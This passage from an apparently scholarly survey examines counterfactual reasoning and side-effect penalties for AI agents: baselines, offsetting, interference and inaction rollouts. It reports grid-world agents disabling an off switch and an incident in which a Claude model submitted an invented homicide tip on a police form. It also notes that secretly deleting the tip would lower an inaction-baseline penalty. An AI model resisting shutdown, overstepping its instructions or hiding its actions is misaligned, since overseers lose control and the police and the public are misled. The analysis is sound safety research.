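Backtracking also can't evaluate some suppositions. In the first version of the model, for example, no background value allows Jim to ask despite the quarrel. Nor can backtracking reveal the direction of causation. Suppose two lamps are always on or off together. The first may control the second, the second may control the first, or one switch may control both. In all three cases, backtracking implies that if the first lamp had been off, the second would have been off too. Intervening to turn off the first lamp turns off the second only if the first controls it. A side-effect penalty based on backtracking could therefore penalize a robot for events that its action indicated but did not cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues see backtracking as a complement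 to interventions and recommend it for diagnosis and explanation, where the question is how a different result would most likely have come about.

### When people backtrack

People use both readings, and the order of the questions can affect which one they choose. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) used a causal structure like the firing squad, where A leads to B and C, which lead to D. They asked what would have happened to A, C and D if B had been different. The questions ran either from the cause A to the effect D or from D back to A. People were more likely to backtrack when explicitly asked about causes, and most didn't backtrack when asked directly about effects.

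This fits Lewis's suggestion that listeners adopt a backtracking reading when someone brings up the past, but other cues matter too. In experiments by Lance Rips, people often inferred that an earlier part of a machine would have been different if a later part had not been running. Rips and Brian Edwards found that the wording of the question and the reliability of the mechanism affected how often people made this inference.

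One model may account for both intervening and backtracking. Charles Kemp extended Pearl's account to include backtracking and showed that the extended version fits data from two earlier sets of experiments, one of which had mostly found interventions and the other backtracking. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026) compares several computational models with existing results, and the best fit comes from one that includes backtracking and is sensitive to order. These findings describe how people interpret a question and don't establish which interpretation a measure of harm should use. They do suggest that anyone collecting such judgements should pay attention to the order of the questions.

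### Dorr's case against miracles

Some philosophers think that even the standard reading should do without miracles. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) begins with a puzzle about determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the distant past and the laws together entail everything that happens, including how many times you blinked a moment ago. Yet it seems that if you had blinked once more, the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have held. Lewis kept the past the same by allowing the laws to be broken, whereas Dorr keeps the laws and gives up an exact match with the past.

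Lewis doubted that a lawful world could stay close to ours for long before Nixon pressed the button, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that, in our best deterministic theories, two histories will stay as close as we like for any finite time if they start close enough together. So some lawful histories differ from ours only microscopically until just before the blink. The growth of small differences then supports Dorr's argument, because these histories soon spread out into many different futures, some of which almost certainly include the extra blink.

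Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, who has spent his career defending a law that is true and deterministic. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a small miracle would have broken that law, and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake. Dorr finds this absurd. It would also let Frank avoid regretting any foolish act by telling himself that acting otherwise would have made his life's work wrong.

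Dorr takes a related case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Alice is confident that a deterministic law is true. She has to affirm or deny it, and she cares only about speaking truly. Under the version of causal decision theory Dorr discusses, she should choose the act that she expects would turn out best if she performed it. Suppose the past would be the same either way. The same past and the same law can't lead to both acts, so a law that would hold if she affirmed it would fail if she denied it. Her denial would then be true whenever her affirmation would be. If the law would be false whatever she did, only her denial would be true. So under this theory, Alice should deny a law she believes.

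One objection is that Dorr's view lets us cause changes in the distant past, since the past would have been slightly different if we had acted differently. Dorr replies that Lewis's transition period already makes the recent past depend on later events, so neither side can treat every such dependence as causation. A harder case is what would have been true if a comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, since the comet would have had to follow a different path through space for weeks or perhaps years. Dorr suggests that we could still hold the Earth's approximate history fixed, including what astronomers saw.

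The changes to history in Dorr's account are far too small to erase a quarrel. If Jim had asked Jack for help, they would still have quarrelled and Jack would still have refused, just as under the intervention. So for most everyday actions, someone measuring harm or side effects can intervene on the action without deciding between Lewis and Dorr.

Others try to avoid the choice. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that we run into trouble if we deny either that the laws would have held or that the universe would have started the same way. *Special-science counterfactuals* proposes that even if fundamental physics is deterministic, the world may be indeterministic at the level of sciences such as psychology. The same history, described at that level, could then have led Jim to ask or to stay silent, without a miracle in either case.

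## Side-effect penalties: when the comparison world branches off

If the supposition is that a machine never started, its designers can build in a small chance that this really happens, so the supposition doesn't require a miracle. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, base a side-effect penalty on this idea. They wanted a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam, without changing the world much along the way. Their AI maximizes

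U = u − μR

where u rewards the goal, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put a ceiling on u but not on R, so that extra paperclips can't make up for an enormous impact. R compares the world with the AI running to a world where it never started.

### A switch that can fail

The start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the signal's arrival, and ¬X is its failure to arrive. ¬X breaks no laws of nature, and a world where it happens can share our whole history up to that moment. The method works even if ¬X is very unlikely, because it uses probabilities conditional on ¬X, which don't depend on how likely ¬X was.

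Armstrong and Levinstein also try to keep the two worlds close after the signal. A sealed box prevents people from seeing whether the AI is running, so any difference comes from the AI's decisions and not from people's reactions to its existence. In one variant, a random selector recommends one of 1,000 stocks if the AI doesn't start. The penalty then compares only worlds where the recommended stock outperforms all the others. Without the AI, the selector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that stock. The AI can give excellent advice because the selector in the comparison world has given equally good advice by luck.

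To measure impact, they describe each world by a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v is one possible set of values for the whole list,

R = maxᵥ | P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X) |

Using probabilities keeps unpredictable effects from counting. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from knowing that the AI was running, so the probabilities barely differ. As in Loewenstein's treatment of Lucky's bet, the comparison resamples chance events rather than holding them fixed.

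Conditioning on ¬X differs from intervening to block the signal, because a blocked signal is also evidence about what blocked it. Suppose storms occur on 10 percent of days, and the signal fails with probability 0.01 on stormy days and 0.001 on calm ones. The chance of a storm is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0009), or about 53 percent, given a failure, and just under 10 percent given that the signal arrived. If storms are on the list, R includes this difference, and the AI could lower its penalty by making storms more likely. Cutting the wire by hand would leave the chance of a storm at 10 percent. The two methods agree if the gas fails independently of everything else. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein say a counterfactual supposition may be preferable for anyone interested in the causal consequences of X, but they use conditional probability for simplicity.

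### Three baselines in symbols

Later researchers mostly replaced the failed switch with no-ops. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this changes the comparison slightly, since an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present, as when an idle robot blocks a doorway.

Let sₜ be the actual state after t steps. Let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state at the same time if the agent had acted as it actually did for the first k steps and then taken only no-ops. The baseline state s′ₜ in the penalty formula can then be any of these:

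- The starting-state baseline is s′ₜ = s₀.
- The inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.

After ten steps, the inaction baseline replaces all ten actions with no-ops, while the stepwise baseline keeps the first nine and replaces only the tenth. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the stepwise version, connects each baseline to an assumption about how the surroundings come to suit what the designers really want. The starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that everything was already in good order. The inaction baseline rests on the assumption that the processes under way at the start would produce good order if left alone, and the stepwise baseline on the assumption that these processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

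All of the baselines are used to measure an agent's impact, and none is a model of good behaviour. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, explains that a baseline represents what happens by default and is used to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes it as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging performance.

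### Sushi and interference

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to test the starting-state baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The robot must reach a goal square. It can walk through the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt, or take an equally long route around it.

Suppose the deviation is 1 when the dish is whole in one state and eaten in the other, and 0 otherwise. The dish was whole at the start, so under the starting-state baseline the robot is penalized by β for every step after the person eats. It can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt. Because the routes are equally long, any positive β is enough to make the robot take away the person's meal. This is an example of interference, where an agent blocks a change it did not cause.

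Under the inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the comparison world, so the robot gets no penalty for letting it happen. The stepwise baseline gives the same result, because a no-op at the step when the dish reaches the person would have made no difference.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn interference into a formal test. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. There is an interference incentive if some policy then does better from the starting state than the baseline policy, here doing nothing. The starting-state baseline fails this test on the sushi belt, because taking the dish beats doing nothing. With either inaction baseline, a robot that does nothing matches its comparison world exactly and pays zero, and no policy can pay less. (If the world contains chance events, this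 argument requires the comparison world to have the same luck as ours.)

### The vase and offsetting

The test doesn't detect trouble that begins only after the agent has acted for the sake of its task. In the vase world, the robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5 without the robot, and that a whole vase counts as a deviation of 1 from a broken one. Under the inaction baseline, the robot has three main options:

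- If it leaves the vase alone, it gets 0.
- If it rescues the vase and keeps it safe, it pays β at each of steps 5 to 20 and gets 50 − 16β.
- If it rescues the vase and then puts it back, so that it breaks at step 9, it pays β only at steps 5 to 8 and gets 50 − 4β.

No positive β makes the robot keep the vase safe. When β is below 12.5, the robot does best by collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions to return to the baseline. When β is above 12.5, the robot does best by never rescuing the vase.

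The starting-state baseline causes no such trouble here, since the vase was whole at the start. Nor does the stepwise baseline. Once the vase is on the floor, it would also be on the floor after a no-op, so the robot has nothing to gain by putting it back. (The step that puts it back does lead to a broken vase later on, and capturing such delayed effects requires an addition to the stepwise comparison.)

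The task reward is part of the problem, because the robot receives it for rescuing the vase and not for keeping it intact afterwards. Vika suggests giving the reward in every state where the task remains done. If the robot received 3 points for each step with the vase intact, it would keep the vase safe for any β below 3. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks also have no distinct finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

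### Telling the baseline's faults from the measure's

So far, the deviation measure has looked only at the dish or the vase. A general penalty can't rely on a designer to name the object that matters, so researchers have used measures based on what the agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues start with reachability. If the best policy takes N steps to get from state x to state y, then in a world without chance

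R(x; y) = γᵣᴺ

where γᵣ is a discount factor. (This R is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's R.) If y is out of reach, the value is 0. With γᵣ = 1, the undiscounted version, only the possibility of getting there counts and not the time it takes.

Unreachability is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state s and averaging the losses:

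d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

For example, a world with two vases has four states, depending on which are whole. The undiscounted measure counts all four states as reachable when both vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, a loss of 1/2, and breaking both leaves one, a loss of 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in either case.

Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues developed, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions and asks how well the agent could do on each. For an action a in state s, the penalty before scaling is

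Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where Qᵢ is the best expected return on reward function i after taking the action, and ∅ is the no-op. The sum counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues generated the reward functions at random, and five were enough to discourage side effects in one of their grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes the penalty in this form, with a designated baseline action in place of the no-op.

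Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in combination with these measures in early, very small experiments. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box irreversibly into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. They scored behaviour with a performance function hidden from the agent, an idea from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the score of the unwanted behaviour.

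For each penalty and each world, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A score of 0 is therefore strong evidence against a penalty, since none of the eight values scored higher. High scores are weaker evidence in a penalty's favor, because a designer in practice would not have the hidden score to help choose β.

The table shows the results for the discounted measures. "Pass" means that the penalty avoided the unwanted behaviour.

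| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | 0 | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |

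The attainable utility penalty behaved like relative reachability in the sushi and box environments. In the vase environment with the inaction baseline, it led to offsetting when it counted all changes. When it counted only losses, the agent sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi environment, 0.98 on the vase and 0 on the box, so a badly chosen penalty was worse than none in two of the three environments.

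The box failures come from the measure, since unreachability fails the box test with every baseline. The sushi and vase failures come from the baseline, but the measure can hide them. Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline because the robot can't get back to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is always 1, so it gives the robot no reason to interfere. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research, says this is arguably a pass "for the wrong reason".

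The undiscounted measures hide the inaction baseline's fault in a similar way. The robot can always put the vase back on the belt, so after the rescue it can still reach every state it could have reached from the baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability is therefore 0, which leaves no penalty to offset. With discounting, if the robot needs five steps to get to the state with the broken vase, the reachability of that state falls from 1 to 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The loss is small, but it recurs at every step until the robot breaks the vase. The penalty is also nonzero if the measure counts gains, because the rescue makes states with a whole vase reachable. The drawback of an undiscounted measure that counts only losses is that it ignores every reversible side effect.

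In a separate comparison, Turner and colleagues used agents that planned nine steps ahead and changed one feature of the attainable utility penalty at a time. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. With the stepwise version of the inaction baseline, it did neither. Two teams with different implementations therefore linked each fault to the same baseline.

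### The off switch

Both teams also tested whether a penalty would lead an agent to resist being shut down. In the test, an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties when the penalties counted only losses, but not when they counted all changes.

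This is because doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which the agent can't reach anything. Staying on is a gain compared with that baseline, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize it. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains partly for this reason, and an agent using their full method, with the stepwise baseline, didn't interfere with the off switch. But counting gains also discourages changes for the better.

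The two sets of results differ for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it.

### The baselines as possible worlds

In Lewis's terms, the starting-state baseline is the actual world at an earlier time rather than a counterfactual world. The inaction and stepwise baselines are counterfactual worlds much like those of Analysis 1. Each departs from actual history with a no-op, the inaction world at the agent's first action and the stepwise world at its latest.

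A theory of nearness can help a designer construct either the inaction world or the stepwise world, but it can't determine which supposition the penalty should use. The inaction world is the nearest one where the robot never acted, and the stepwise world is the nearest one where it didn't act just now. The stepwise world shares more history with ours, which counts toward nearness in Lewis's ranking, but that ranking only compares worlds where the same supposition is true, so it can't be used to choose between these two.

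Offsetting resembles what happens in Lewis's fizzle world, where history returns roughly to its old course. Lewis gave such approximate similarity little or no weight, but a penalty with the inaction baseline rewards the robot for it, because a broken vase makes the room more like the one in which the robot never acted.

Designers can't solve this by counting only perfect matches, because almost any action would then get the maximum penalty, as irreversible actions do under unreachability. Armstrong and Levinstein note that even the difference between X and ¬X rearranges particles, and that such differences compound over time. Lewis could come close to counting only perfect matches because he was choosing a comparison world, while a deviation measure has to quantify how far the actual world is from one already chosen. The measure therefore has to give credit for approximate similarity, and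 if the comparison world branched off long ago, an agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own work. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by making the rescue part of the history that both worlds share.

Grid worlds also make it unusually easy to return to the baseline. Lewis observed that in a world with just one atom, returning to actual history would take no bigger a miracle than leaving it. A grid world is almost as simple, because a few variables describe its whole state and the robot has few traces to remove. Outside grid worlds, other people respond to what an agent has done. The vase's owner, for example, may have filled it with flowers by the time the robot puts it back on the belt. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change may do severe harm if people have since made decisions that depend on it.

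## Side-effect penalties: delayed effects and unsafe inaction

The stepwise baseline avoids such reversals, but it can miss delayed effects because its comparison world replaces only the latest action with inaction. Suppose a robot lets go of a vase at the top of a tower, and the vase takes three steps to reach the ground. Just after the release, the vase is in mid-air in the actual world and in the gripper in the comparison world, but it is whole in both. One step later, the comparison world includes the release, so the vase is falling there too. It breaks in both worlds when it hits the ground, so a penalty based only on whether the vase is whole stays at zero throughout.

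A measure based on reachability would detect this drop, because states with an intact vase become unreachable as soon as nobody can catch it. But the measure can still miss damage that the robot could prevent and doesn't.

### Looking ahead with no-ops

The usual fix is to add inaction rollouts, which forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. A model of the environment produces one forecast from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two. When the robot lets go of the vase, the vase breaks in the forecast from the actual state but not in the one from the baseline, so the penalty applies immediately. It applies only once, because at the next step both forecasts start with a falling vase.

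A single penalty is enough if nothing can save the vase. Krakovna and colleagues describe a problem that arises when the vase can be saved. In their example, the agent has to go to a store, and wind will knock over a vase in the house if the front door stays open. Suppose the penalty is β whenever the two forecasts disagree about the vase.

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing more, the vase would break, whereas if it had done nothing instead of opening the door, the vase would be safe. The agent pays β.
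2. If it now walks on, the vase breaks. The vase would also break after a no-op, so the agent pays nothing more.
3. If it closes the door instead, the vase survives, although it would have broken after a no-op. A penalty that counts all changes charges another β for this, and one that counts only losses charges nothing.

The agent's total penalty is β if it leaves the door open and either 2β or β if it closes the door. Closing may also take time, so no value of β gives the agent a reason to do it. In the inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house, so the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. An agent that leaves the door open therefore receives a penalty at every step after the vase breaks, which gives it a reason to close the door.

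Krakovna gave a more dangerous example in 2020. A car has to reach the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, a no-op keeps it moving at the same speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The forecast includes this collision as soon as the car accelerates, so the agent is penalized for the accident at the start of the trip, whether or not it later happens. At the light, driving on matches the no-op, so it incurs no penalty, while braking may be penalized as a deviation. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the car never set off and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to stop.

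Lindner and colleagues object that the rollouts assume the agent does nothing after its current action, so an agent that jumps can't prepare to land. They suggest rollouts that follow a different policy, such as the agent's own. An agent that was going to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But once the door is open, the stepwise baseline still gives the agent no reason to close it, so an accurate forecast would have the agent walk on and leave it open.

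### Which effects the agent should undo

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are both forms of offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both, and the inaction baseline can encourage both. Designers want the agent to close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but they don't want the agent to undo the rescue, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. So there is a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding unwanted offsetting. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Krakovna said she had once thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but cases like the door had changed her mind.

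She proposed two remedies, both using the inaction baseline. One is to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. The other is to restart the baseline each time the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the comparison world would restart with the vase on the floor, so putting it back would bring no benefit. The agent receives no reward on the way to the store, so the comparison world still has a closed door and the agent has a reason to close the real one.

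Restarting works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. It also requires rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, or delayed damage would enter the new baseline without being penalized. Krakovna called the idea "a bit hacky" in the interview, where she and the host also discussed an agent that builds a polluting nuclear power plant. If the agent is rewarded when the plant starts running, the comparison world from then on contains both the electricity and the pollution. The rollout gives the agent a reason to install filters before the restart, but afterwards it has no reason to clean up.

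Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the completed task causes, but could undo the other effects of its actions. This lets it close the door, since being at the store doesn't cause the door to be open. It doesn't separate the plant's electricity from its pollution, because a running plant causes both.

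### Paying to restrict oneself

An agent is inconsistent over time if it would give up some reward to restrict its own later choices. Stuart Armstrong showed that attainable utility penalties can make an agent inconsistent in this way. In his example, a robot earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty tracks how well the robot could achieve another goal, reaching a red button, which is worth γⁿ when the robot is n steps away.

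The robot's starting square and the blue button are each 7 squares from the red button. The short route to blue takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of red, so its penalties total 2(γ³ − γ⁷). The long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 squares from red, so its penalties total 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰). With γ = 0.99, the totals are about 0.076 for the short route and 0.385 for the long one.

Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for 14 turns, and that the last move to red has to be south. Red is then at least 15 turns away. Walking the short route doesn't change this, since the robot would have to wait for the block to end anyway. It incurs a penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or about 0.072, when it sets the block, and none for the walk. So it prefers to restrict itself, even though visiting the red button was never its goal.

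This calculation uses the stepwise baseline, but Armstrong's argument applies to all three baselines. With the inaction or starting-state baseline, the comparison robot stays 7 squares from red, and the agent's penalty is |γⁿ − γ⁷| for each step it spends n squares from red. The penalty would be zero if the agent could arrange for red always to be exactly 7 turns away.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong attributes the problem to penalties that depend on the best the agent could do, rather than to resetting the baseline at every step. The agent can change the best it could do by restricting its own actions, which gives it a reason to restrict them. It has no such reason if the penalty depends only on the actual and baseline states. Armstrong adds that whether the agent counts as inconsistent depends partly on how its state is described. A designer could record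 the block as a feature of the robot's state and call the agent consistent, but the robot would still put itself in a state where it couldn't move south.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

So far, doing nothing has been harmless unless the agent had already set something in motion. Lindner and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving on a highway. Suppose that doing nothing at a bend would cause 20,000 dollars of damage, careless steering would scrape the guardrail and cause 3,000 dollars of damage, and careful steering would cause none. A penalty that counts only losses relative to doing nothing is zero for the scrape, because the crash would have been worse. A penalty that counts all changes relative to doing nothing favors the scrape over careful steering, because the scrape differs from the crash by only 17,000 dollars, while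 careful steering differs by 20,000.

Rollouts don't solve this. A car that steers around this bend and then does nothing leaves the road at the next one, so the forecasts with and without steering both contain a crash. The inaction baseline is safe if the car was parked when the agent started, but not if the agent took over from a human driver at full speed.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues want it to be only what happens by default. The default is a reasonable comparison when a person is eating sushi, but much less so when people depend on the agent to keep acting, as passengers do.

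Designers can replace the no-op with a competent fallback policy, such as slowing down and pulling over, much as clinical guidelines can replace "no treatment" in judgements of medical harm. If pulling over would have caused no damage, the scrape counts as 3,000 and careful steering as zero. But Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy takes expert time and isn't always feasible. Designers must also specify some of the good behaviour in advance, which side-effect penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

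Chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow into large ones, pose another difficulty. If even ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, every action takes the world far from the baseline. A high penalty weight β then stops the agent from acting, while a low one may not deter it from causing a hurricane. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. Describing the world in coarser terms helps only partly, since a change in the weather shows up even in a coarse description.

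Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. Krakovna and colleagues give an example against averaging. A person enters a room and knocks over a vase in 10 percent of cases. A robot that stopped the person each time, but broke the vase itself in another 10 percent of cases, would leave the overall probability of a broken vase unchanged. A penalty based on averages would be zero, although the robot had interfered in some cases and caused damage in others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want the same chance events to occur in both worlds. In a simulator, they can reuse the random seed, the number that determines those events, but they don't know how to do this elsewhere.

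### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. They therefore proposed giving the agent an extra reward for how well it could do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. As with reachability, a task i that takes Nᵢ(s) steps from state s is worth γ to the power Nᵢ(s).

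This reward alone would encourage the agent to take away the sushi, since some future tasks might need it. So they add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and pay out for a future task only when both agents could have finished it. At the end of the current task, the extra reward is

β × average over i of γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

where s′ is the reference agent's state. The person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, so tasks that need it are worth nothing whatever the real agent does. A vase that is whole in that world still counts, and the agent loses reward by breaking it. In a world without chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

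In grid-world tests, the version without a reference agent took the sushi in every episode, and the full version never did. The full version also avoided breaking a vase and getting boxes stuck. For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let it earn its full task reward. A designer could choose β this way without a hidden score, which makes these results more convincing than the earlier ones. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. There, a neural network approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

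The method still needs a baseline policy, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice open. If the baseline is to do nothing, and that wrecks the car on the winding road, the reference agent can't complete any future task that needs the car. Those tasks are then worth zero, so the real agent has no incentive to look after the car.

### Penalties since 2025

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In a layout where the vat blocked the agent's path, an agent trained only to reach its goal smashed the vat to get past, which freed the trapped person in 98.7 percent of episodes. Adding a side-effect penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3 percent. Tong and colleagues restored it to 99.8 percent with a separate reward based on the trapped person's situation.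 A comparison with doing nothing can't give the agent a reason to rescue the person, because the person is also trapped in the comparison world.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalize agents without using a comparison world. They train language-model agents with a reward for success and penalties for breaking explicit rules, such as a ban on deleting files with a destructive command. A program checks each action against the rules, using only the action and the state before it. On TerminalBench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer, a small model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for one trained on success alone. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks.

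With penalties and no reward for success, the agents stopped completing tasks. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap and recommend penalizing forbidden actions but never a lack of progress. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a training method for language-model agents that does penalize no-ops. No-ops fell from 3.0 to 1.7 percent of steps during training with this method, but rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent with a standard one. Each method's figures come from a single training run, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

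### What counts as doing nothing online

In the interview, Krakovna said that doing nothing is not well defined outside toy environments. For example, an agent might have started moving a company's records to a new database and scheduled an email for the evening. "Doing nothing" could mean issuing no further commands, in which case the transfer continues and the email goes out. It could mean stopping everything the agent has started, which might leave the records half moved. Or it could mean that the company had never used the agent, in which case an employee might have moved the records instead.

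*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses this last meaning. Its model has a separate set of transition probabilities for a world with no agent, in place of a do-nothing action. This removes the ambiguity about running jobs, but someone has to estimate what people would have done without the agent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models, including getting around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the form was a police tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide, and Claude Haiku 4.5 filled it in with an invented sighting. Anthropic had told the model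 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The model could easily have done nothing here by leaving the form blank. The deviation measure is harder, because sending a form removes hardly any of an agent's options, so a penalty based on reachability would have been close to zero. Krakovna thinks an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. A rule like Li and Shi's would have worked if someone had thought to write one for police forms, but the instructions were already a list of rules and didn't cover this case.

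The choice of baseline affects what an agent has reason to do after sending such a tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model submitted the tip on July 18, and neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until the company found it in its logs on September 28. Under the stepwise baseline, the tip becomes part of the comparison world one step after submission, so an agent has no reason to withdraw it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent was never there and the police received no tip, so undoing the submission would lower the penalty. But secretly deleting the tip would bring the world closer to that baseline than telling the police would, because telling them is another change. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", so they would presumably have preferred to be told.

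## Harm measured against a default action

Definitions of harm, like side-effect penalties, need a comparison world. The penalties apply to changes in the world whether or not anyone ends up worse off, while harm concerns how things go for a particular person. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, credits Joel Feinberg with an influential version from 1986. Justin Klocksiem defended the account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), and Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes it as the most popular one.

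Immerman explains part of its appeal with a patient whose disease is steadily worsening. A treatment slows the decline but doesn't stop it, so the patient ends up worse off than before. A comparison with the past therefore wrongly counts the treatment as harmful. The starting-state baseline for side effects has the same fault. Comparing the patient with the same patient untreated gives the right answer, because the disease is present in both worlds.

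### What happens instead

"Without it" doesn't specify what happens instead of the act. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case where the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both eyes, although he could also have left Batman alone. Spraying one eye harms Batman compared with leaving him alone, but benefits him compared with spraying both. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states the account in terms of the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. If the Joker's intentions determine which world is closest, he sprays both eyes in that world, and the account implies that he did Batman no harm.

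Immerman concludes from a similar case that the replacement act must be neutral, neither helping nor harming the person. He proposes comparing an act with doing nothing to that person, which is close to the no-op in side-effect penalties.

There may also be several closest worlds. *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) gives the example of Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to drive but dies before she gets there. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to a gang that would enslave her. If the rest of her life would have been worth 5 on one road and −5 on the other, the value of her death is indeterminate between these figures. Pitcovski and Peet find that tolerable, but they are more worried that, if physics involves chance, almost every event has a few equally close alternatives where things go bizarrely well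 or badly.

### A formula for harm

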